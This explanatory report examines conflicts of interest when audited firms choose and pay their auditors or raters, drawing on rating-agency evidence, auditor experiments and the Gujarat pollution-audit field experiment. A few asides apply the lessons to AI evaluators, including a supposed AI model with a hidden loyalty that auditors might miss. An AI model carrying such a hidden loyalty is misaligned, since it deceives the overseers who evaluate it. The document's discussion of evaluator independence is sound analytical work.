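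The documents are good evidence of the agencies' motives and what they knew, but weaker evidence of what the ratings would have been without the fees. The subcommittee spent two years on two agencies, both paid by issuers, and did not study Fitch. Investigators who read a large company's emails will probably find some worried analysts, even at a company whose ratings had held up. Nobody knows how many warnings the agencies received about problems that never happened.

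The subcommittee's argument about profit also applies when someone other than the issuer pays, because an agency that earns a fee for each deal still wants more deals. If a public fund had paid Moody's for every mortgage security it rated, Moody's would no longer have feared losing a particular bank's business, but strict grades would still have shrunk the market and its income.

### The case for honest error

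The agencies say they misjudged the housing market. Weill (2010) testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed the residential mortgage securities it had rated had enough protection against losses. Weill was not a neutral witness, since he ran the team that monitored those ratings in 2007, but there are good reasons to take the explanation seriously.

The agencies had little evidence of how high-risk borrowers would behave if house prices stalled or fell, which mattered most. High-risk loans were new on this scale, so there were few long-term records of their performance, and the records of ordinary mortgages were a poor guide to how borrowers behave in such conditions. A model built on this data would predict that good loans in one region would offset defaults in another. But when prices fell, subprime and Alt-A borrowers defaulted in large numbers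 across the country.

Some of the best-informed people in the market made the same mistake as the rating agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the greatest losses on CDOs fell on arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG, Ambac and MBIA, which had promised to cover other investors' losses. They had trusted their own models and kept the AAA tranches, or the supposedly even safer "super-senior" ones. If the banks had believed they were simply buying AAA ratings, it would have been foolish to keep so many of these securities. Nobody was paying AIG to overrate securities whose losses it would have to cover.

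This is the strongest evidence against the claim that everyone knew the grades were false, but it is weaker evidence that the agencies judged well and were unlucky. The banks' shareholders bore the losses, while the bankers who made the deals earned bonuses on volume, much as David Duncan prospered at Andersen from an account that could ruin the firm. The banks and guarantors also held the top tranches with little or no capital set aside against losses, which made them cheap to keep. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, told the Commission that it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were right. Investors like Chau relied on the ratings, so their losses show that they believed the agencies but are little evidence of what an independent analyst would have concluded.

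Whether the agencies believed their own ratings mattered in court. Pension funds that had bought $5 billion of securities from Thornburg Mortgage, a lender that went bankrupt, sued the agencies for ignoring the risks. According to Whalen, the case failed because the funds could not show that the agencies knew their ratings were false. Plaintiffs in that position must prove that an agency lied, so it is not enough to show that the agency failed to look closely enough to discover its ratings were wrong.

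Being paid by issuers may have made the agencies less thorough in examining the securities they rated. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, did not think the agency had been getting its CDO ratings wrong in 2005, but said it was not "allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right". Moody's could have spent more on gathering loan records and testing its assumptions against a fall in house prices, but this would probably have led to smaller AAA tranches and fewer deals. An agency in this position can overrate securities without falsifying anything, by putting off research that its clients would dislike, while its analysts sincerely believe their model.

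Model error and conflict of interest can overlap. An error that came from missing data would have happened under any payment system, but one that persisted because correcting it would have lost the agency business is partly a result of the fee, even if everyone involved was sincere. The two kinds of error look the same from the outside. An AAA rating on 90% of a deal could mean that an analyst believed defaults were nearly independent, that a manager wanted to keep the client, or that nobody had questioned the assumptions.

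### How much can researchers attribute to payment?

It is hard to isolate the effect of issuer payment mainly because issuers paid for nearly all the ratings in question, leaving few AAA mortgage ratings that are alike except for who paid. By Whalen's figures, issuers supply 90 to 95% of the agencies' revenue. Researchers can instead compare how much ratings were inflated for different banks and under different levels of competition. A shared error about house prices should have inflated the ratings of every bank's deals by about the same amount. Favours to clients should be larger for banks that bring more business, and should grow when a rival agency is ready to take that business.

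Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how ratings changed between 1998 and 2006, as Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P, which had dominated the market for decades. According to a summary by Xu and colleagues, ratings rose, moved less closely with bond yields (the returns that investors demand for taking risk) and became worse at predicting default. The last two results suggest that safer borrowers were not the whole reason ratings rose, because in that case the ratings should have predicted default as well as before.

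The study is weak evidence about the effect of payment itself, because issuers paid for ratings both before and after Fitch's rise. Fitch's growth made it easier for issuers to threaten to leave, so the study is better evidence about the effect of letting issuers choose their rater. This fits the contrast with Underwriters Laboratories, which also charged the companies it judged but had hardly any competitors. Payment and choice can't be fully separated, since an agency fears losing a client mainly because the client pays. Fitch also grew during a credit boom, when lenders of every kind became more relaxed about risk, so some of the decline in quality might have happened with only two agencies.

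More competition does not always make ratings worse. Xu and colleagues cite Doherty and others (2012), who found that a competitor's entry into the market for rating insurance companies led to better information. They also cite work suggesting that when investors are the customers, a new agency can win experienced investors by being more precise. Agencies compete for the business of whoever chooses them, and an issuer who wants to borrow cheaply has little use for a precise rating of a weak bond.

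In July 2008 the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, polled its members about the agencies. Whalen reports that 11% said they had seen an agency change a rating under pressure from an issuer or investor. Of those, 68% thought the agency had done it to gain future business or avoid losing the client, which is about 7% of all respondents. The members were giving their impressions of someone else's motives, during a crisis for which many people already blamed the agencies. The poll is still hard to reconcile with the idea that payment had no effect, but it can't show how many of the failed AAA grades such pressure explains. Issuers would rarely have needed to pressure an agency that had quietly loosened its model in advance.

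## How does being chosen and paid by the client change what an auditor reports?

Andersen and the rating agencies reported generously on clients who paid them well, but no one can observe what they would have reported without the fees. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the fees with models, and psychologists with experiments. They describe three ways a client can get a better report than it deserves. The auditor may knowingly go easy on a client to keep its future business. The client may consult several honest auditors and publish only the most favorable opinion. Or the auditor may come to see the accounts as the client does and sincerely believe the favorable report. A reform that stops one of these may have no effect on the others.

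### Future income

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. By this definition, an auditor who discovers 80% of breaches and reports half of those has an audit quality of 40%. Skill and effort determine how many breaches the auditor discovers, and the share reported depends on what the auditor would lose by reporting them.

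DeAngelo worked out that loss in a companion paper, summarised in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986). A new auditor has to learn how the client's business and records work, so the first year costs more than later ones. Auditors competing for the client bid below cost for the first year, a practice called low-balling, and expect to recover the loss through later fees that exceed their costs. The winner then needs the later years just to break even, and the client can end them by changing auditors. So an auditor may make no unusual profit over the whole relationship and still depend heavily on keeping the client.

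Suppose an audit will bring in $5 million a year above cost for the next ten years. At a 10% discount rate, which allows for later money being worth less, that income is worth about $31 million today. The auditor has found a problem that the client wants left out of the report, and it expects to lose the client if it insists on reporting it. If the auditor leaves the problem out, there is a 5% chance that someone will later expose the omission, which would cost the auditor $400 million in damages and lost business. The expected penalty is therefore $20 million. An auditor that cared only about money would leave the problem out and be about $11 million better off on average.

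Fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Income at stake | Expected penalty today | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.7 million | $20 million | Keeping quiet |
| Fees exceed cost by $3 million a year | $18.4 million | $20 million | Reporting |
| Only four years of work remain | $15.8 million | $20 million | Reporting |
| The chance of exposure is 8% | $30.7 million | $32 million | Reporting |
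| The penalty is $650 million | $30.7 million | $32.5 million | Reporting |
| The penalty comes five years from now | $30.7 million | $12.4 million | Keeping quiet |

A regulator can therefore change the client's importance to the auditor, the size of the penalty or the chance of detection. It can also take away the client's power to dismiss the auditor. If the client could neither end the contract early nor renew it, a bad finding would not cost the auditor any future fees from that client. Even an AI evaluator that refuses developers' fees could have something to lose, because access to the next model could take the place of the $31 million.

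DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent, because a firm that protects one client risks the income from all the others. In the example, the firm would lose $400 million if its thirteen other clients of the same size left. A firm with three such clients has only two others to lose, worth about $61 million, so a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of about $3 million. Simunic and Stein describe the income from the other clients as a "collateral bond" against cheating.

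Some evidence supports the prediction. Xu and colleagues cite Geiger and Rama (2003), who found that the four largest firms gave clean opinions to troubled companies less often than smaller auditors did. They also cite Heron and Lie (2009), who found that backdating executives' stock options, a way of quietly raising their pay, was more common at companies with smaller auditors. Both findings fit DeAngelo's argument, but large firms may instead be better at discovering problems, or may turn away the riskiest clients. Simunic and Stein also object that nobody had shown auditors' costs fall much after the first year. DeAngelo's argument could still hold without that drop, because an auditor would depend on the client if later fees exceeded costs for some other reason, such as the trouble of switching auditors.

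A more serious weakness is that the model treats the audit firm as a single decision-maker, which Andersen was not. Suppose the partner in charge would lose $300,000 a year for ten years if the client left, a loss worth about $1.8 million today. If the firm's 1,000 partners share the $400 million penalty equally, this partner's share of the expected cost is $20,000. A larger firm has more to lose, but each partner bears a smaller share of the loss, so DeAngelo's reasoning could be right about firms and still predict poorly what a partner will sign.

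### Shopping among honest judges

Rating shopping can occur even when every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model (*Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, 2009), each agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer discloses only the most favourable one.

The harm depends on who decides which grades investors see. Suppose each of three agencies, independently of the others, wrongly gives the top grade to 30% of weak bonds. An issuer that publishes only the best grade can then show a mistaken top grade for 66% of weak bonds (1 − 0.7³). If the issuer had to publish all three, a majority would be wrong for only 22% of them, even though the agencies' grades would be the same.

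The issuer gains only if the agencies disagree. If three agencies always made the same mistakes, an issuer that consulted all of them would still get a wrong rating 30% of the time. Honest agencies disagree most about complex securities, and Skreta and Veldkamp think the growth in such securities explains why ratings became inflated only in the years before the crisis. Suppose an asset is worth $100 and each agency's estimate typically misses by about $1 in either direction. The highest of three estimates will average about $101. If the asset is so complex that estimates typically miss by $10, the highest of three will average more than $108, although each agency is still right on average.

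Investors who understood this could adjust the published estimate downward, but they would need to know how many agencies the issuer had consulted. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal but had not been hired.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) studies rating agencies that can lie. As in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, some investors take ratings at face value. They might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform. Other investors understand the conflict of interest and allow for it.

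In their model an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A single agency posts its fee, studies the investment and gets an imperfect signal of its quality. It then offers the issuer a grade, and the issuer pays only if it wants the grade published. No issuer buys a bad grade, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one. If the agency knowingly overrates an investment that later defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on.

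The agency lies when the fee exceeds what it expects to lose by lying. Suppose it sees a signal that an investment is bad, and such signals are right 90% of the time. Bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency would lose future profits worth $5 million if an investment it rated well defaulted. Lying then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.2 × $5 million, or $900,000, so a $1 million fee makes it profitable. If a boom cuts the default rate of bad investments to 5%, the expected cost falls to $225,000. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be most inflated in booms, when bad investments are least likely to be found out and more investors trust the grades. Trusting investors will pay more for an investment with a good grade, and the agency can charge the issuer for part of that increase.

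Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can be worse than one, even though a second agency should improve investors' information. If a lone agency gives a bad grade, the issuer can hide it but has nothing better to publish. With two agencies, an issuer that gets one good grade and one bad can publish the good one and set a price that only trusting investors will pay. Better-informed investors notice the missing grade and stay out, although many of them would have bought at a lower price.

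This is not a general case for monopoly, because the comparison assumes that a substantial share of investors are trusting, and two honest agencies still do better than one that lies. Bolton and colleagues found that one agency always did better than two in a simple two-period version of the model, where an agency's reputation is worth whatever profit it can make later. But real agencies expect to stay in business longer than that.

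Both distortions disappear from the model if issuers must pay before the agency starts work and must publish every grade. Prepayment alone removes the agency's reason to lie, but the issuer can still hide an honest bad grade. However, an agency that already has its money has less reason to work hard, and it may do as little as possible if issuers can't observe the quality of the work. Bolton and colleagues therefore also recommend public oversight of rating methods. They warn that issuers may still shop for grades by sounding out agencies without formally asking for one.

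Companies have more trouble shopping for audit opinions than for ratings. Xu and colleagues left shopping out of their model of auditing because changing auditors is expensive and often makes investors think the company is hiding something. Opinion shopping is also difficult to detect. If a company receives a critical opinion, changes auditors and then gets a clean one, the new auditor may be more lenient, or the company may have corrected its accounts. To tell which, a researcher has to estimate what the old auditor would have said the second time. Companies that win a concession by threatening to leave don't appear in records of auditor changes.

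### Sincere bias

An auditor can also reach a wrong conclusion in good faith. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If the theory is right, the threat of punishment will have less effect than the future-income model predicts, because an auditor who sincerely believes that the accounts are fair will not think they have omitted anything they could be punished for.

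Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether an auditor's role alone affects judgment. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five hypothetical problems that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a losing football team whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million, and had recorded the $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset meant to capture what a business is worth beyond its separate parts. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

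Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the second group. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The first group's own valuations were also more favorable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An eight-point gap is modest, but the treatment was very weak. The auditors had no real client, did not have to justify their answers to anyone and earned nothing by approving. They also had reasons to be on guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently moved from Andersen after its conviction. However, Moore and colleagues chose problems at the edge of what the rules allowed, so the gap might be much smaller in routine audits.

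Two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, investigated what causes the bias. The volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first commented on their clients' valuations in reports that both clients saw. Each adviser then gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters asked advisers to make this valuation as impartial as possible, and paid them a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

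In the first of these experiments, sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Moore and colleagues paid some advisers a flat $9 and others a share of their client's gains. For a third group, part of the pay was a reward that the client could choose to give afterwards, much as an auditor depends on the client for next year's contract. How advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private valuations. Even those on a flat fee, who could gain only by being accurate, leaned towards their own side.

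The advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other experiment, Moore and colleagues paid all advisers a flat fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat next to them and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The level of contact made no significant difference either. When asked, 57% of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all advisers' valuations were that close.

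These experiments are better evidence that a role can bias people than that money can't. Each had only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were small, and nobody risked a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Some advisers may have wanted their private figure to match what they had just said in public. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that professionals probably feel the same pressure more strongly, since people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done.

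Experiments with experienced auditors suggest that money and role may influence them together. In *Contingent economic rents*, 73 partners from four of what were then the five largest accounting firms judged a case. The case varied in whether the auditor had won the client by low-balling and whether the client also paid for other services. Both kinds of future income made the partners keener to keep the client, and they then read the evidence in the client's favour before reaching a decision. If money biases judgement in this way, the $31 million in the earlier example could affect an auditor who never does the calculation. Xu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Russo and others (2000) that auditors tended to distort information to support the opinion their client preferred.

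*Auditors Dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business, describes a study in which highly experienced auditors considered whether a client in merger talks should correct its accounts. Some read that the client had asked them to weigh the corrections in light of the talks, without openly asking them to waive any or tying the request to keeping the job. Others read that the client had openly asked them to waive further corrections and said they would keep the job if the merger went ahead. Pressure from the client reduced the auditors' scrutiny, and so did pressure from their own firm. An audit firm that rewards its partners for keeping clients happy can therefore cause bias even when no client asks for it.

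Moore and colleagues conclude that ending partisan allegiances may be the only way to end the conflict. In practice, the auditor should work for someone other than the company under audit, as in the field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that the next section describes. Their conclusion suggests a problem for a rival-faction audit team, because its members would already have allegiances, like the experts whom opposing sides appoint in court. The same problem could affect AI evaluators that rely on charitable funding, since they may take no money from the developer but still think of it as their client.

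### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

The usual defence of issuer-pays is that an auditor won't risk its reputation for one client. Many economists think this makes the dangers manageable, because honest companies have good reason to avoid an auditor known for leniency, and investors who lose money can sue.

Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that clients respond to evidence about an auditor's quality, in this case peer reviews, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. After the reviews, firms with clean results gained 3.5% more clients on balance. Firms whose reviews noted significant weaknesses but were otherwise clean lost 0.3%, and firms with modified or adverse reviews lost 6.8%. These losses suggest that most companies were not looking for a lenient auditor. But the clients were reacting to published reviews, and a firm that quietly gives in to a client on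 one audit usually has no published finding against it.

Older evidence on whether investors value a large auditor's name gives the reputation argument less support. Simunic and Stein describe a study by Nichols and Smith (1983) of 51 companies that switched between one of the eight largest audit firms and a smaller one. Share prices tended to fall when a company left a large firm and rise when it joined one, but the differences were not statistically significant. On fees, Simunic (1980) found that large firms charged no more than small ones in the US, while Francis (1984) found that they charged more in Australia. Simunic and Stein thought the evidence "suggestive but inconclusive", partly because it is hard to find large and small audit firms with comparable clients.

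In Xu and colleagues' model, making auditors pay more for their mistakes does not make audits more accurate. Every listed company has to buy an audit, so competing auditors can add the expected fines to their fees. Punishing the managers who made the false claims works much better. In the earlier example, by contrast, a larger penalty persuaded the auditor to report. The results differ partly because that auditor had already found the problem and could avoid the penalty by reporting it. Xu and colleagues' auditors are also liable for frauds they honestly missed, so for them the fines are partly an ordinary cost of doing business. Penalties should therefore work better against concealment than against failure to detect.

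If income from a client biases an auditor's judgment, auditors who also sell their clients a lot of consulting should be more lenient. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* cites two studies of audit firms' consulting after Sarbanes-Oxley. Lisic and others (2019) found that growth in the firms' consulting revenue had no significant effect on audit quality overall or on investors' view of it. Donelson and others (2020) found mixed effects when the largest firms bought consultancies.

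This is mildly reassuring about consulting as a business, but it doesn't settle whether a particular client's fees influence the partner who audits it. Both studies come from a period when the law already restricted what auditors could sell to their audit clients, and much consulting revenue comes from companies that the firm doesn't audit. An average across a whole firm could also hide a few offices that depend heavily on one client, as Andersen's total revenue hid how much its Houston office depended on Enron. Studies of individual clients have a different problem, because a company with tangled finances may need more advice and also have worse accounts. Its consulting fees would then rise with its accounting problems even if its auditor were honest.

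Reputation and liability probably restrain an auditor who is tempted to hide a finding, provided someone is likely to discover it. They are much weaker remedies for shopping, where every auditor may have behaved well, and for sincere bias, where the auditor sees nothing to hide. The table shows how each of the client's powers contributes to each problem and which remedies fit.

| | Future income | Shopping | Sincere bias |
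|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing** | Competition for the job encourages low first-year fees, which the auditor must recover later | Essential: the client can consult several auditors | Probably the most important: the auditor feels that it works for the client |
| **Paying** | Essential, though access or other benefits can replace money | Not essential: shopping works even if the auditors are unpaid | No significant effect in Moore and colleagues' small experiments, but future income swayed audit partners in another |
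| **Dismissing** | Essential: the client can cut off the income after a bad finding | Lets the client try again with a new auditor | Adds pressure to see things the client's way |
| **Publishing** | Public findings make omissions easier to detect | Essential: the client can hide the unfavourable findings | An auditor who has defended the client in public may come to believe the defence |
| **Remedies that fit** | Fixed terms, less dependence on one client, better detection, penalties for concealment | Publication of every finding, or a single auditor whom the client doesn't choose | An auditor who works for someone else |

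## Do findings change when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

In the best experiment on this question, findings changed a lot. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers chose and paid the auditors themselves for about half of a group of factories. Auditors then reported pollution much more truthfully, and the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. But the researchers changed several things at once, so separating the effect of choice from the effect of payment also requires other evidence, none of it from an experiment as good as this one.

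### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because inspections did not seem to be controlling pollution. The system required each heavily polluting factory to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

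Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information, and audit prices supported this. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. People in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements, because low-balling to win a client might explain a low price in the first year but not a low average.

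The sample was 473 factories, about nine in ten of them textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 233 factories chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules as follows:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, from certified firms that had volunteered, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
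3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

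The accuracy score averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the re-checks across nine pollutants. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so auditors scored badly mainly when they consistently reported too little pollution.

The other 240 factories carried on as before. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these factories, without warning their auditors or giving the results to the regulator. This let Duflo and colleagues compare audit reports with re-checks under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again in a separate survey of both groups.

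The gap between reports and truth under the old system was largest for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the re-checks. Pollution varies from day to day, so honest readings would often differ from re-checks ten days later, but they should be too high about as often as too low. They would also be very unlikely to fall just under the limit 73% of the time, as the auditors' readings did. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors invented the data. Auditors also reported some very clean factories as just inside the limit, probably because writing down such a figure was cheaper than measuring the real one.

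| | Factory chose and paid | Researchers assigned and paid |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings within the limit in audits and in re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

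The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still placed too many particulate readings just under the limit. Pollution readings varied so widely that, for one common measure of organic waste in water, a shift of just 0.13 standard deviations (the typical spread of readings) equals 89% of the legal limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to fall within the limit at factories the researchers had assigned to it. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this difference, because the same firm reported more or less truthfully depending on the terms of the job. The comparison with re-checks is less certain for these firms, because the estimated improvement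 shrinks from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant.

Pollution at the factories with assigned auditors fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. The average reduction also depends on a few control factories with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they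 call these figures "far from definitive".

### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy pay. Testing every combination of the first three would have split the factories into eight groups of about 59, too small for reliable estimates. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund paid but factories still chose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones. Re-checks alone would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still get more work. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Assignment without re-checks would leave room for bribes, and assignment without a regulated fee might leave the auditor too little money to take measurements.

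This is mostly economic reasoning, although Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were fairly likely. The experiment offers direct evidence on two parts of the reform, both related to checking the auditors' work. Reported pollution at the factories with assigned auditors fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other factories stayed flat. The jump could have another cause, since all the assigned auditors got accuracy pay at the same time, but it is hard to think of one that would affect only this group. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently faced a re-check became more accurate at factories that still hired them directly, perhaps because they began to expect re-checks there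 too.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to a change in their terms of work, but weaker evidence about which terms matter. Paying auditors from a central fund may not account for the whole effect, because the fund also paid nearly twice the usual price, and some of the improvement may have come from auditors who could now afford to take the measurements.

The re-checks worked because a second team could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Many audit questions can't be checked this way. A second accountant's estimate of a subsidiary's value is another opinion, and a second team probing an AI model for a hidden loyalty might miss it just as the first did. The Gujarat auditors were also mostly making numbers up, so we can learn little from the experiment about the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found among accountants. Duflo and colleagues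 expect some details of the reform to change in other markets. For example, they suggest assignments longer than one year for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books. They also warn that the re-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers?

The two largest rating agencies began charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years they rated many of the same bonds but were paid by different people. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings serve as a benchmark, because a change in the economy or in a bond should affect both agencies' ratings.

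While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the average issuer about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect was small compared with the inflation of mortgage ratings before 2008.

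After issuers began to pay for ratings, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had the most reason to please the issuer. In the version of their study published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues identified these bonds by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. They conclude that paying gave issuers more bargaining power.

However, a higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This is consistent with the higher ratings reflecting better information. An issuer that hires an agency has a reason to show it private records, and an agency that knew little about a company might have rated it low as a precaution. Ratings of small or weak companies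 may change most when an agency learns more about them, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found among weaker bonds fits both explanations.

It is fairly clear that the change of payer raised S&P's ratings, but much less clear that it reduced their accuracy. Default records are a better test of accuracy than the gap between two agencies' grades, and for the 1970s they seem to favour issuer-paid ratings. This may not hold for the 1990s and later, when issuers had more power over the agencies.

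An agency funded by subscriptions can rate a bond without the issuer's consent, and the issuer can't fire it. Once issuers paid, they could threaten to stop. S&P's switch therefore changed both who chose the agency and who paid it, as happened in Gujarat.

### Rating agencies that investors pay

A few agencies still charge investors rather than issuers. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to identify default risk, even after adjustment for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest. These results are consistent with a conflict of interest, but the two agencies also use different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

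Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in method alone should not depend on how much business the issuer might bring.

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began rating it. Issuers paid S&P, while investors paid Egan-Jones, a small agency that added companies one after another. Once Egan-Jones covered a company, S&P's ratings of it became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes became more informative. Egan-Jones probably preferred to rate companies that investors were already worried about, and the investors' attention might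 have improved S&P's work anyway. Even so, the result is the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found after Fitch grew. An issuer unhappy with its S&P rating could hire Fitch, but it could not hire Egan-Jones. Egan-Jones sold its ratings to the issuer's lenders, so S&P had more to lose from being visibly wrong.

The case that investor-paid ratings are inherently better has weakened over time. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2019) found that investor-paid agencies had tended to change their ratings before issuer-paid agencies did, but that this lead weakened after US reforms between 2002 and 2006. From 2002, each group's changes helped predict the other's. Issuers paid the large agencies throughout, so regulation or public criticism may have improved those agencies' timeliness.

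*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, this difference suggests that payment is not the main influence on rating quality. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often.

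### What do investors want from a rating?

Investors are less neutral than the usual argument for charging them for ratings assumes. One who owns a bond benefits from a higher rating, while one who has bet against it benefits from a lower one. Tang, Peytcheva and Li's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students played the part of rating analysts. All of them saw the output of a credit rating model for two companies. They gave higher ratings when the agency's most important client owned a stake in the companies and lower ones when it had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the companies' other investors were sophisticated and more likely to notice. Students are an imperfect substitute for analysts, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

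According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the rating agency Egan-Jones told the SEC that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. The SEC found that the agency's staff did know in some cases, and that the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, at least three times. Egan-Jones and Egan settled with the SEC in 2013. The SEC's order also found false statements about the firm's experience and violations of conflict-of-interest rules. These findings don't prove that any client's position changed a rating.

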